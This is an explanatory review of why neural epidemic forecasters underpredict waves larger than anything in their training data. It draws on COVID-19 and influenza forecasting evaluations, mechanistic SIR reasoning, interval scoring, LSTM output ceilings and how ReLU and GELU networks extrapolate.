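# Neural epidemic forecasting when a surge exceeds every earlier wave

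## Epidemic waves, neural forecasters and distribution shift

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many infections, hospital admissions or deaths a population will record over the coming days or weeks. Hospitals and health agencies use the estimates to plan beds, staff and vaccination. Most research covers forecasts of no more than about four weeks, according to the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022). Reported infections tend to rise and fall in waves as new variants arrive or people change their behaviour. Many researchers now forecast these waves with neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until the outputs match past data.

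A network trained on past waves has no example of a wave bigger than all of them. In *Metapopulation Graph Neural Networks*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained forecasters on Japan's earlier COVID-19 waves and tested them on the fifth, in the summer of 2021, a surge unprecedented in the data. Here, a "surge beyond the training range" means a wave whose case counts exceed the highest count in the model's training data.

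### How a neural forecaster learns

Suppose a region has reported its cases every day for 400 days. The modeller chooses a window, the stretch of recent data the network takes as input, and a horizon, how far ahead it forecasts. If both are 14 days, the first example has days 1 to 14 as its input and days 15 to 28 as its target. Each later example starts one day after the previous one. The last input with a full target ends on day 386, so the record yields 400 − 14 − 14 + 1 = 373 examples. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses these settings.

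The network f, with adjustable parameters θ, turns the L counts in a window into a forecast. A loss function ℓ measures how far that forecast fell from what happened h days later. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

loss(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(x(t−L+1), …, x(t); θ), x(t+h) )

Here x(t) is the count on day t, and the sum runs over the days on which a training window ends. Cao and colleagues used the absolute error for ℓ. They updated the parameters after each batch of 32 examples and stopped training once the error on a separate validation set had not fallen for 20 passes through the data.

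The training loss is averaged over days, although ideally the network would learn from waves. Neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, so 373 examples may contain only two or three waves' worth of independent information. The loss also covers only observed data. It would be the same if the network gave absurd forecasts for inputs at twice the highest recorded count, so training does nothing directly to correct them.

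Careful forecasting studies split their data into training and test sets by date, not at random as in much of machine learning. With a random split, a test window ending on 10 March could sit between training windows ending on 9 and 11 March that contain nearly the same numbers, which would make the test too easy. The Google-search study trains on the first 223 windows and tests on the last 150, while Cao and colleagues divided their 539 days into training, validation and test periods in the ratio 6:1:1. If the biggest wave comes last, all of it falls in the test period.

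In practice, forecasters retrain their models as new data arrive. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) imitated this in *SpatialEpiBench* on 11 epidemic datasets. Every eight time steps, they retrained each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations and scored its next eight forecasts. For daily data, 100 observations cover a little over three months, so even a wave smaller than last year's can exceed everything in the training set.

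### Why a wave grows and why it turns

To see why past waves are a poor guide to the height of the next, it helps to have a mechanistic model, meaning one built from equations for how infection spreads. The standard one is the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who are removed, through recovery or death:

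dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The removal rate γ is the share of infectious people who stop being infectious each day.

In a city of a million people with 100 infectious, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1. On the first day, the 100 infect 30 others and 10 recover, which leaves 120 infectious. On the second day, those 120 infect 36 and 12 recover, which leaves 144. New infections and recoveries are both proportional to I, so I grows exponentially, by a fifth every day, and doubles in just under four days. New infections run at 30 a day at the start, 186 a day after ten days and about 1,150 a day after twenty. By then only about 5,600 people, roughly half of one per cent of the city, have caught the disease,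 and the curve shows no sign of levelling off.

The ceiling comes from S, because infections rise only while βS/N is larger than γ. Growth has slowed to 5% a day when half the city is still susceptible. The wave peaks when a third is still susceptible, because new infections then equal removals, and the number infectious shrinks by 4% a day when only a fifth is. The ratio β/γ, here 3, is the basic reproduction number R₀. Multiplying it by S/N gives the effective reproduction number, and infections start to decline when that falls below 1. In the plain SIR model S can only fall, so the model produces only one wave, as Fujii, Nakata and Ojima (2024) point out in *Heterogeneous risk attitudes and waves of infection*.

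Real epidemics often have several waves, and a wave often starts to fall long before a city runs out of susceptible people, because people change what they do. If residents cut their contacts until the transmission rate β drops from 0.3 to 0.08, infections shrink by 2% a day with nearly everyone still susceptible. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modeled this by letting transmission fall as daily deaths rise. In a simulated population of 10 million with R₀ = 3, where 50 deaths a day are enough to halve transmission, deaths settle near 100 a day. That level depends on how many deaths people will tolerate, which past case data don't directly show. The model matched real epidemics only partly. In most of the 17 US states they examined, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, and Weitz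 and colleagues had to add a term for fatigue.

Fujii and colleagues simulate a population in which 95% of people are at first too cautious to be at risk. These people gradually become less cautious and refill the susceptible pool, causing repeated waves. Making the virus 1.5 times as transmissible lowers the early peaks and raises the late ones, whereas a plain SIR model would suggest higher early peaks. These are simulations with chosen parameters, but they make it doubtful that knowing the transmission rate β would be enough to predict the height of the next wave.

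A forecaster usually does not know the transmission rate β or the susceptible share S. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress that surveillance records cases or deaths, and that many different hidden histories fit the same record. For example, with a recovery rate γ of 0.1 a day, an epidemic with β = 0.15 and everyone susceptible grows by 5% a day, and so does one with β = 0.3 and half the population already immune. The two could produce the same counts for a fortnight, but the first starts to decline after a third of the population has caught the disease, and the second after a sixth.

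### Extrapolation and two kinds of shift

A model interpolates when it predicts within the range of its training data, and it extrapolates when the inputs or outputs lie outside that range. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) describes this problem in epidemics, where models trained mostly on periods of low incidence have to forecast severe outbreaks. If the highest daily count in training was 1,000, an input of 1,500 cases a day is out of range, but the model has to extrapolate even before cases pass 1,000. At 900 cases a day, rising 5% daily, the input is still within range, but the correct forecast for 14 days later is about 1,780 if that growth continues. A fitted straight line continues past the last data point, but a neural network doesn't necessarily continue the trend.

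Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) makes the usual distinction between covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, and concept shift, in which only the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes.

Covariate shift occurs if travellers bring ten times as many infections into a region as at the start of any earlier wave, while the variant and people's habits stay the same. Case counts are ten times higher, but each infectious person still infects as many others, so a count that would have doubled in two weeks still doubles. Concept shift occurs if the government announces restrictions and two weeks of rising cases, which used to precede a further rise, now precede a fall. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which models behaviour and infection together, describes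 this as a loop in which rising cases frighten people, frightened people transmit less, and the relationships learned from earlier data fail around the moment of intervention, when a forecast would be most useful.

The textbook division between covariate shift and concept shift becomes unclear when a surge exceeds every earlier wave. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the new inputs lie outside the old ones. If a network trained on counts up to 1,000 fails at 3,000, one can describe the failure as a change in the rule, or as a rule that always held but that the network had no data to learn. The training data cannot be used to distinguish the two, because they contain no counts above 1,000.

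The label also depends on the network's inputs. With a more transmissible variant, 500 cases today lead to far more in two weeks than they used to, so the rule has changed for a model that takes in only today's count. If the model also takes in the growth rate, its input reflects the faster growth, and the old rule (carry the growth forward) may still work.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether a new wave has changed the epidemic's level of cases, its speed of growth, or the rule linking its recent past to its near future. Suppose case counts in the training data never passed 1,000 and never grew faster than 5% a day.

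| Situation | Count today | Growth in the window | Count 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training example | 500 | 5% a day | 990 |
| New level | 3,000 | 5% a day | 5,940 |
| New speed | 500 | 20% a day | 6,420 |
| New rule (contacts drop today) | 500 | 5% a day | 377, after falling 2% a day |

A forecaster that extended the recent growth would get the new level and the new speed right but miss the new rule, forecasting 990 when the true count is 377. A forecaster that relied only on which counts usually follow a count of 500 would also miss the new speed. Real surges combine these changes. A variant speeds up growth, the faster growth carries cases past the old maximum, and then alarm or immunity slows the spread.

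### Scoring a forecast

The persistence baseline, the simplest forecaster, predicts that the latest observed value will continue. Lyu and colleagues found that no method in their benchmark beat persistence on even half of its own predictions overall, and that during outbreaks all but two did significantly worse than persistence. This is surprising, because in a wave growing 5% a day a persistence forecast is too low by half at two weeks. The models forecast far too few cases during outbreaks even when each had its best set of epidemic add-ons. Lyu and colleagues counted any marked rise as an outbreak, record-breaking or not, so these results concern rising waves in general.

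Many forecasts come as ranges, and for these the usual measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside. An 80% interval (α = 0.2) from 800 to 1,200 scores 400 if 1,000 cases occur, and 400 + 10 × 800 = 8,400 if 2,000 do. The WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast m:

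WIS = 1/(K + ½) · ( ½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ )

ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. A lower WIS is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. The WIS is in units of cases, so surge weeks count most in a yearly average. Researchers often divide a model's WIS by a baseline's, and a ratio below 1 means the model did better.

The score also reflects how far a forecast missed. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome turns out to be 190. By the figures in their *Correction* (2022), the WIS is 105.3 for the forecast centred on 60 and 88.9 for the one centred on 80, and a lower WIS is better. The logarithmic score, another common measure, ranks the forecast centred on 60 higher because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. For a hospital planning beds, the forecast centred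 on 80 would probably have been more useful.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated range, so a 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Average coverage can be close to this target even when the intervals fail during a surge. For example, a model whose 95% intervals contain the outcome in 47 of 50 weeks has 94% coverage, even if the three misses were the weeks when hospitals filled up.

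Can a model trained only on smaller waves beat persistence when forecasting a larger one, with forecast ranges that still contain the outcome? If an ordinary neural forecaster cannot, what changes to its inputs, equations or training data would let it do so?

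## What happened to forecasts when a wave outgrew earlier ones

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collaboration with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran the largest test of epidemic forecasts so far. From July 2020, it collected weekly forecasts of reported cases from universities, companies and a few individuals. Teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome, so they could not adjust a model to the wave it was forecasting. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million of these forecasts, which 24 teams made for one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. These forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because some 9.4 million were for single counties, only about 280,000 were for states and territories, and they all cover the same few waves.

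### Three COVID-19 waves in the United States

In November 2020, as the winter wave took off, the 95% intervals of the Hub's ensemble missed the outcome in more than half of the states and territories, even one week ahead. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed in two or three. The ensemble, which is the median of the submitted forecasts, was generally the Hub's most reliable forecast. Coverage also fell below 50% while cases were rising in the Delta wave of 2021 and the Omicron wave. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last ensemble forecasts it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

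Teams generally forecast too few cases while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In the worst periods, the ensemble had often forecast a possible or probable rise, but a slower one than occurred. Most teams' forecasts were still too low at the peak.

Only seven of 22 models beat the persistence baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The Hub's version of that baseline always predicts no change as its central forecast, with a range built from past week-to-week changes. It still outscored most teams during growth because its ranges were wider. The teams' forecasts therefore failed partly because they were overconfident, which is a separate fault from setting the central forecast too low.

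Forecast coverage collapsed during the Delta wave even though national cases peaked below the previous winter's wave, so record case counts alone are unlikely to explain the failures. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the effective reproduction number to sort weeks into growth, peak, decline and trough, and adjusted the scores for the number of cases. Most teams still did worst in growth phases and next worst in declines. Rapid change seems to be enough to make forecasts worse, even when case counts stay within the range of earlier waves.

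Few of these models were neural networks, so the Hub's results are not a verdict on neural forecasting. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, describe how the Hub's models worked. Going by their descriptions, at least three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated had a neural part, and none of the three was a neural network alone:

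- LNQ-ens1 averaged a neural network with two models built from decision trees.
- UVA-Ensemble combined a recurrent neural network, an autoregression (a formula that forecasts a series from its own recent values) and an epidemic model.
- Microsoft's DeepSTIA joined a deep network to an SEIR model, which is an SIR model with an extra stage for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on.

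LNQ-ens1 and DeepSTIA were among the six models that beat persistence at both the state and national levels. LNQ-ens1 was also the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. Its submissions covered the winter of 2020–21, when the wave was larger than any before it, so they are evidence that a model with a neural component can forecast well during a record surge. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the result came from the neural network, another component or the team's setting the weights by hand each week.

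Other kinds of model did no better as a group. Chharia and colleagues analysed 51 models from the Hub, and about two-thirds had larger errors four weeks ahead than a forecast of no change. About a third did worse than a straight-line trend, and no type of model was consistently the most accurate. They scored models by average percentage error, which favours low forecasts because only overestimates can be more than 100% wrong. The models they class as hybrid, most of which contained no neural network, had an average error of 261%, so some of their forecasts must have been far too high.

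### Influenza seasons of unusual size

Influenza allows a more direct look at neural networks because it returns every year at a different size. In *Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan*, Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2021) forecast weekly patient numbers in Japan's 47 prefectures one to five weeks ahead. They compared several neural networks with a linear autoregression over four test seasons. For each season, they trained on three earlier years and tuned on the year just before the test. Their best network passed information between prefectures in proportion to the number of commuters between them.

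Murayama and colleagues plotted influenza forecasts for Okayama prefecture. All of them were below the true peak in 2018, when the season grew much larger than in previous years, and above it in 2020, when the season was smaller. They assume that the models had learned the scale of the most recent years, which would explain both errors, but they did not test this and show the pattern for only one prefecture. The 2020 forecasts may also have been too high because people in Japan began taking precautions against COVID-19 early that year, which probably reduced influenza as well.

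Averaged over all prefectures, the small season was harder to forecast than the large one. Murayama and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the season's average.

| Model, five weeks ahead | R² in 2017–18 (large season) | R² in 2019–20 (small season) |
|---|---|---|
| Network using commuting data | 0.65 | 0.01 |
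| Plain recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| Linear autoregression | −0.40 | −3.46 |

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a series one step at a time and carries forward information from earlier steps. The linear model performed worst in both seasons, so using a simpler model did not help at this horizon.

In the peak week of the 2024–25 season, US hospitals admitted more than 50,000 influenza patients, compared with peaks of fewer than 30,000 in 2022–23 and fewer than 25,000 in 2023–24, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026). The peak came in early February, whereas the two previous seasons had peaked in December. CMU-TimeSeries has historically been one of the best models in FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting hub. Early in the season, it forecast a modest rise followed by a decline, but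 admissions kept climbing. Redman and Mullany think the model probably missed the climb because it drew on past seasons, which had peaked earlier and lower.

Redman and Mullany's own model had the opposite fault. It is not a neural network, but fits the growth or decline in a short recent window and projects it forward without using earlier seasons. It beat both CMU-TimeSeries and persistence in the first five weeks, then overshot the peak badly. Over the whole season its national WIS was 8,745, against 7,210 for persistence and 6,117 for CMU-TimeSeries. Redman and Mullany then tried capping its forecasts, after the fact, at the highest level of the previous two seasons. Real admissions went far above the cap, but it still cut the WIS to 6,276 because the overshoots near the peak had been so large. A model therefore has to predict roughly when growth will stop, as well as the growth itself.

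### How long a record makes a wave unprecedented

The 2024–25 season was the third full season in which FluSight used hospital admissions as its target, so "larger than anything before" meant larger than two other seasons. The CDC's Influenza Hospitalization Surveillance Network has a longer record and covers about 9% of the US population. O'Halloran, Habeck and colleagues compare its rates back to 2010–11 in *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*.

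| Measure | 2024–25 | Highest earlier season on record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US admissions in the peak week, since 2022–23 | over 50,000 | under 30,000 (2022–23) | over 1.6 |
| Peak weekly rate per 100,000, since 2010–11 | 13.5 | 10.2 (2017–18) | 1.3 |
| Season total per 100,000, people aged 75 and over, since 2010–11 | 599 | 727 (2017–18) | 0.8 |

With the longer record, the gap at the peak shrinks from at least two-thirds to about a third. Among people aged 75 and over, 2024–25 was not a record. O'Halloran and colleagues suggest that the type of virus partly explains this. People of that age have some protection from childhood against H1N1, which made up much of the 2024–25 season, while H3N2 dominated in 2017–18.

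Even in the longer record, 2024–25 had the highest peak and the highest total for all ages together since 2010–11. Only 2017–18 came close. Hedman (2026), in *Game Over for the Baseline*, used an algorithm to find atypical seasons, and it flagged 2017–18, 2023–24 and 2024–25. A network trained on the whole series would therefore have one severe season to learn from, out of about a dozen. It would also have to convert rates from a 9% sample into admissions for every state. COVID-19 forecasts in November 2020 could not draw on a longer record, because the pandemic was less than a year old.

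### Test periods that stop before the surge

Whether a published test includes a surge beyond the training range depends on where its authors end the data. Banerjee, Dong and Shi (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Synchronous Graph Transformer network (STSGT) for COVID-19 forecasting*, built a neural network that treats US states as linked points on a map and learns which states and days to weigh most. It uses 12 days of case counts to forecast the next 12. They split their data by date:

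| Part of the data | Dates | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 March 2020 to 28 July 2021 | the winter wave of 2020–21 |
| Validation | 29 July to 28 September 2021 | the height of the Delta wave |
| Test | 29 September to 30 November 2021 | the decline of Delta and the first rise of the next winter |

Over the two-month test period, the network's average error was 945 cases per state per day, against 1,076 for the next best network. National cases in those months stayed well below the winter peak in the training data. Banerjee and colleagues ended their data on 30 November because Omicron then began to dominate and cases reached a new high, and they believed the model would need retraining to forecast that surge. The study therefore doesn't show whether the network could have forecast Omicron. Cao and colleagues, in contrast, kept Japan's record wave in their test period.

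Two other choices in the study would matter even with a later end date. The first is scaling. Networks train better on numbers of moderate size, so modellers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Banerjee and colleagues did this separately for the training, validation and test data. Suppose daily cases had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 800 in training, and a surge in the test period had a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000. A day with 9,000 cases is 10 standard deviations above the training mean but only one above the test mean, so test-period scaling would give the network an ordinary-looking input. A forecaster working in real time could not scale this way, because the calculation uses days that have not happened yet.

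The study also lacks a persistence forecast. Its simple baseline is ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series, whose errors on a logarithmic scale mean its forecasts were off by a factor of about 400. An error that large suggests a fault in the setup rather than a hard problem, so beating this baseline is weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

### A neural network that beat the ensemble during Omicron

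The best evidence on the other side comes from Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*. Their LSTM forecasts daily hospital admissions in each US state for the next 28 days. It uses the state's recent cases and admissions, along with other states' admission rates, weighted by how many Facebook friendships link each of them to that state. They tested it on 15 weekly forecast dates in the Delta wave and 10 in the Omicron wave (6 December 2021 to 7 February 2022).

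In the Omicron wave, the LSTM's average error was 66 admissions per state per day, compared with 108 for the Hub's ensemble and 132 for persistence. Its WIS was 45, compared with the ensemble's 71, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, compared with the ensemble's 69%. The LSTM also did best in the Delta wave, but by less. These margins come from a period when nearly every published forecast did badly.

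The width and penalty parts of the WIS show where the gain came from.

| Wave and model | Width | Penalty for forecasting too low | Penalty for forecasting too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, LSTM | 6.9 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Delta, Hub ensemble | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Omicron, LSTM | 10.5 | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| Omicron, Hub ensemble | 18.9 | 24.1 | 28.8 |

The LSTM was no better than the ensemble at avoiding forecasts that were too low, and in the Delta wave it was somewhat worse. It outperformed the ensemble because its ranges were narrower and, in the Omicron wave, because it did not overshoot. Wang and colleagues report that the LSTM detected the start of the decline while the other models kept projecting growth. But the LSTM's average error was larger than the ensemble's on 13 and 20 December 2021, when admissions were climbing and hospitals most needed warning.

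To a large extent, the network's training data included conditions comparable to the January 2022 surge. Wang and colleagues retrained it every week on the latest 15 months, so even the last model's data included the peak of the 2020–21 winter. National admissions passed that peak by about a third in January 2022, whereas case forecasters faced a rise to more than three times the earlier peak. Wang and colleagues also trained on admissions per head of population, pooled across states, so a state heading for its own record could resemble another that had already been through a worse winter. By January, the training data also included December's rise.

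The comparison also appears to be retrospective. Wang and colleagues submitted forecasts from the model to the Hub during parts of the pandemic, and in the published test each model used only data up to its forecast date. But they could refine the design after seeing the outcome, which the Hub's teams could not. Wang and colleagues also scored every model against admissions smoothed over seven days. Their network had trained on smoothed numbers, while the Hub asked its teams to forecast daily admissions as hospitals reported them. That probably favours the LSTM, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

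The result was fragile. In one experiment, adding case rates in socially connected states as another input raised the average error from 66 to 127, almost as high as persistence's. There were about 13 reported cases for every admission during Delta and about 29 during Omicron, so a network that had learned how many admissions follow a given number of cases was using a rule that no longer held.

### Why models of every kind failed

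The Australian government had its own forecasting group, and its record is useful because none of the models was a neural network of the usual kind. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 real-time forecasts of daily cases from July 2020 to December 2022. Three of the four models were mechanistic, and the fourth was an autoregression fitted to case data from around the world, including other countries' large waves. Their ensemble was well calibrated while Australia kept infections low. Then the country reopened, and the first Omicron wave, BA.1, arrived at the end of 2021. The models' forecasts of that surge were overconfident, first too low and then too high, and they placed the peaks about two weeks late.

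Moss and colleagues give three partial reasons for the mechanistic models' errors. Vaccines were much less effective against Omicron, the share of infections that testing detected changed quickly, and people mixed less during the school holidays. All three are examples of concept shift.

An example shows how much the first reason can matter. Suppose 90% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine blocks 80% of infections. The virus then spreads as if 28% of the population were susceptible (the 10% who are unvaccinated, plus a fifth of the other 90%). If a new variant cuts the protection to 30%, that figure rises to 73%. A model that still uses 28% underestimates the effective reproduction number by a factor of 2.6, even though its equations are right.

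The second reason is that case counts can miss growth when testing falls behind. If 10,000 people catch the virus on one day and testing finds half of them, the official count is 5,000. If daily infections double within two weeks but overloaded laboratories find only a quarter, the count is still 5,000. A neural or mechanistic model fitted to those counts would estimate that the epidemic had stopped growing.

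Some of the failures in big waves are not specific to neural networks. Correct equations do not help much if the numbers that go into them have changed. Of the 26 US models in the Lopez evaluation, only three assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. Moss and colleagues also found that relaxing the assumptions about immunity and detection did not fix the late peaks, so part of the error remained unexplained.

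Castro, Ares and colleagues gave a more pessimistic explanation in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), arguing that no model can work out the peak from the growth phase. They fitted an SIR model with a lockdown term to Spain's first wave and found that its forecasts were reliable only briefly before the range of plausible outcomes widened very quickly. The same happened with error-free artificial data, so better reporting would not solve the problem. Small differences in growth rate compound. An epidemic growing 5% a day is 3.9 times larger after four weeks, and one growing 6% a day is 5.1 times larger, but a fortnight of noisy counts may not be enough to tell them apart. The turning point is even harder to forecast, since epidemics with the same early curve can peak at very different sizes.

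This seems right about precise forecasts, and it is a reason not to judge a model by whether it hit the peak. But it does not justify the poor coverage. If the future is that uncertain, a well-calibrated 95% interval should be very wide, yet the US intervals missed more than half the time one week ahead, well before uncertainty had much time to compound. Castro and colleagues themselves concluded that forecasters should give probabilities of different outcomes.

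Their argument also applies to what a model can infer from the epidemic curve, but forecasters sometimes have other information. In early June 2022 the Australian ensemble forecast falling cases in every state and territory, in line with the latest counts. On 16 June the group received genetic data from New South Wales, which let them estimate how much faster the new BA.5 variant was spreading than the older ones. They added this estimate to the mechanistic models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, although reported cases showed no such trend. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. Nationally, the BA.5 wave stayed well below the BA.1 peak, so it did not exceed all earlier waves, but the models forecast the turning point correctly using information that the case counts did not yet contain. Deaths in the United States were easier to forecast than cases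 for a similar reason, since cases rise before deaths do.

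## Why a network's forecasts stay near the range it was trained on

Changes in immunity, testing and behaviour cause errors in models of every kind, but a neural network can also forecast too few cases in a record wave because of how it is built or trained. Some designs cannot output a number much higher than those in the training data. More often, the network could output a higher number, but the rule it learned in training doesn't produce one.

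### Output ceilings

The simplest ceiling comes from combining two common design choices. Many modellers use min–max scaling, which rescales the counts so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. Some also pass the final output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose value always lies between 0 and 1, to rule out negative forecasts. If the highest count in training was 6,000 a day, an output of 1 means 6,000, and the network's forecasts always stay below that because the sigmoid approaches 1 without reaching it. The sigmoid's input has to be 4.6 for a forecast of 5,940 and 6.9 for 5,994.

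Scaling alone does not cap forecasts. If the output is a plain weighted sum, the network can forecast 8,400, which is 1.4 on the scaled axis. But scaling that draws on the test period, like that of Banerjee and colleagues, can hide a cap. In *Deep Transformer Model with Pre-Layer Normalization for COVID-19 Growth Prediction*, Fitra, Yudistira and Mahmudy (2022) rescaled 750 days of Indonesian case counts to lie between −1 and 1 before setting aside the last 60 days for testing. A record in those 60 days would set the top of the scale, so the network would never have to forecast above it.

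An LSTM can have a ceiling even when its output is a plain weighted sum. At each time step it updates a memory, the cell state c, and passes on a hidden state h = o · tanh(c). The output gate o lies between 0 and 1, and tanh is another S-shaped function, with values between −1 and 1. Every element of h therefore stays between −1 and 1, however large the memory grows. The forecast is b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, where training fixes the weights wᵢ and the constant b, so it can never exceed

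ceiling = b + Σ |wᵢ|

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derived this limit for networks that predict river flow from rainfall. A toy epidemic version might have four units, counts scaled so that 6,000 cases is 1, a bias b of 0.1, and weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The ceiling is the bias plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5, or 9,000 cases a day. This network could forecast 8,400 cases, more than it ever saw in training, but not 11,760.

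A network's ceiling depends on its training data, because large targets push the weights up. Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of 531 US river basins, and more than 6,000 daily flows in the test period exceeded the ceiling of their basin's network. When they trained one network on all the basins, only 10 flows exceeded its ceiling. Pooling may have helped Wang and colleagues' hospital-admissions LSTM in the same way, since it trained on every US state at once.

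Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured how close an LSTM comes to its ceiling. They trained networks on Swiss rivers, then replaced the rain on wet days with storms of a size expected there once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The table gives flows in millimetres of water per day over the river's catchment.

| LSTM | Ceiling from the formula | Highest flow it produced | Highest flow in its training data |
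|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Swiss rivers | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss rivers | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss and US rivers | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Even with an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, the smallest network forecast a flow of no more than 60 mm a day. In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm, but the forecast flow rose by only 6%. In one-day storms, tanh had flattened out in at most about three-quarters of the units. Baste and colleagues traced much of the remaining loss to the gates, which use sigmoid functions. The input gate, which controls how much new information enters the memory, often blocked the extreme rain, or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory already held.

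These measurements come from rivers, which respond to rain, an outside input, whereas an epidemic forecaster's input is mostly past values of the series it has to predict. The formula holds for any LSTM with this kind of output, but an epidemic LSTM could have a ceiling well above any plausible wave. During Omicron, Wang and colleagues' network received about the same penalty for forecasting too low as the Hub's ensemble, so any ceiling it had did no obvious harm.

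### Straight lines beyond the data

Most other networks mainly use units whose output has no upper bound, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training places the creases where there are data, so beyond the data the function continues along its last flat piece.

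Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, turned this picture into a theorem. Let f be the trained network and v any direction in the space of inputs, and move outwards from the origin along v. Then, for every step h > 0,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β · h  as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. In words, the output far from the data is a straight line. The theorem also gives a rate: the slope is within ε of its final value once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof covers a feedforward network (one that passes its inputs straight through without a memory) with two layers and a squared-error loss. It also assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions exactly.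 Xu and colleagues therefore trained ordinary ones with various depths, widths and learning rates, and a straight line fitted their outputs outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. The lines began almost immediately beyond the data.

A ReLU network can forecast a larger wave correctly if the wave grows at a rate seen in training, even though the network extrapolates linearly and epidemics grow exponentially. Cases growing 40% a week curve upwards when plotted against the date, so a straight line soon falls behind, but plotted against the previous week's cases they form a straight line with slope 1.4. In terms of the theorem, moving outwards from the origin means keeping the pattern of an input window and enlarging its scale. For example, a window of 1,000 then 1,400 cases points in the same direction as one of 4,286 then 6,000, and the correct next values, 1,960 and 8,400, are in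 the same proportion as the windows.

The theorem does not guarantee that the line has the right slope. Xu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, when the true rule is linear, the network will recover it given enough data that cover every direction. Epidemic records leave out most directions, because counts are never negative and neighbouring days resemble each other. Subtracting the mean makes some inputs negative but does not supply the missing patterns. When Xu and colleagues restricted some of the inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training range became much larger, even though the rule was still linear. The largest windows in an epidemic record also come from around the old peaks, when growth had already slowed, so the slope that the network extends into a record wave may be that of a wave that was ending.

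Many recent networks, including most transformers, replace the ReLU with a smoother unit called the GELU, which the theorem does not cover. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested the GELU by training 64-unit networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, then running them on x from −6 to 6.

- The ReLU network carried on at roughly its last slope, as 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, when the true value is 36.
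- The GELU network also ended in straight lines, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. A single GELU is flat on one side, but a network contains units facing both ways. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000.
- The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

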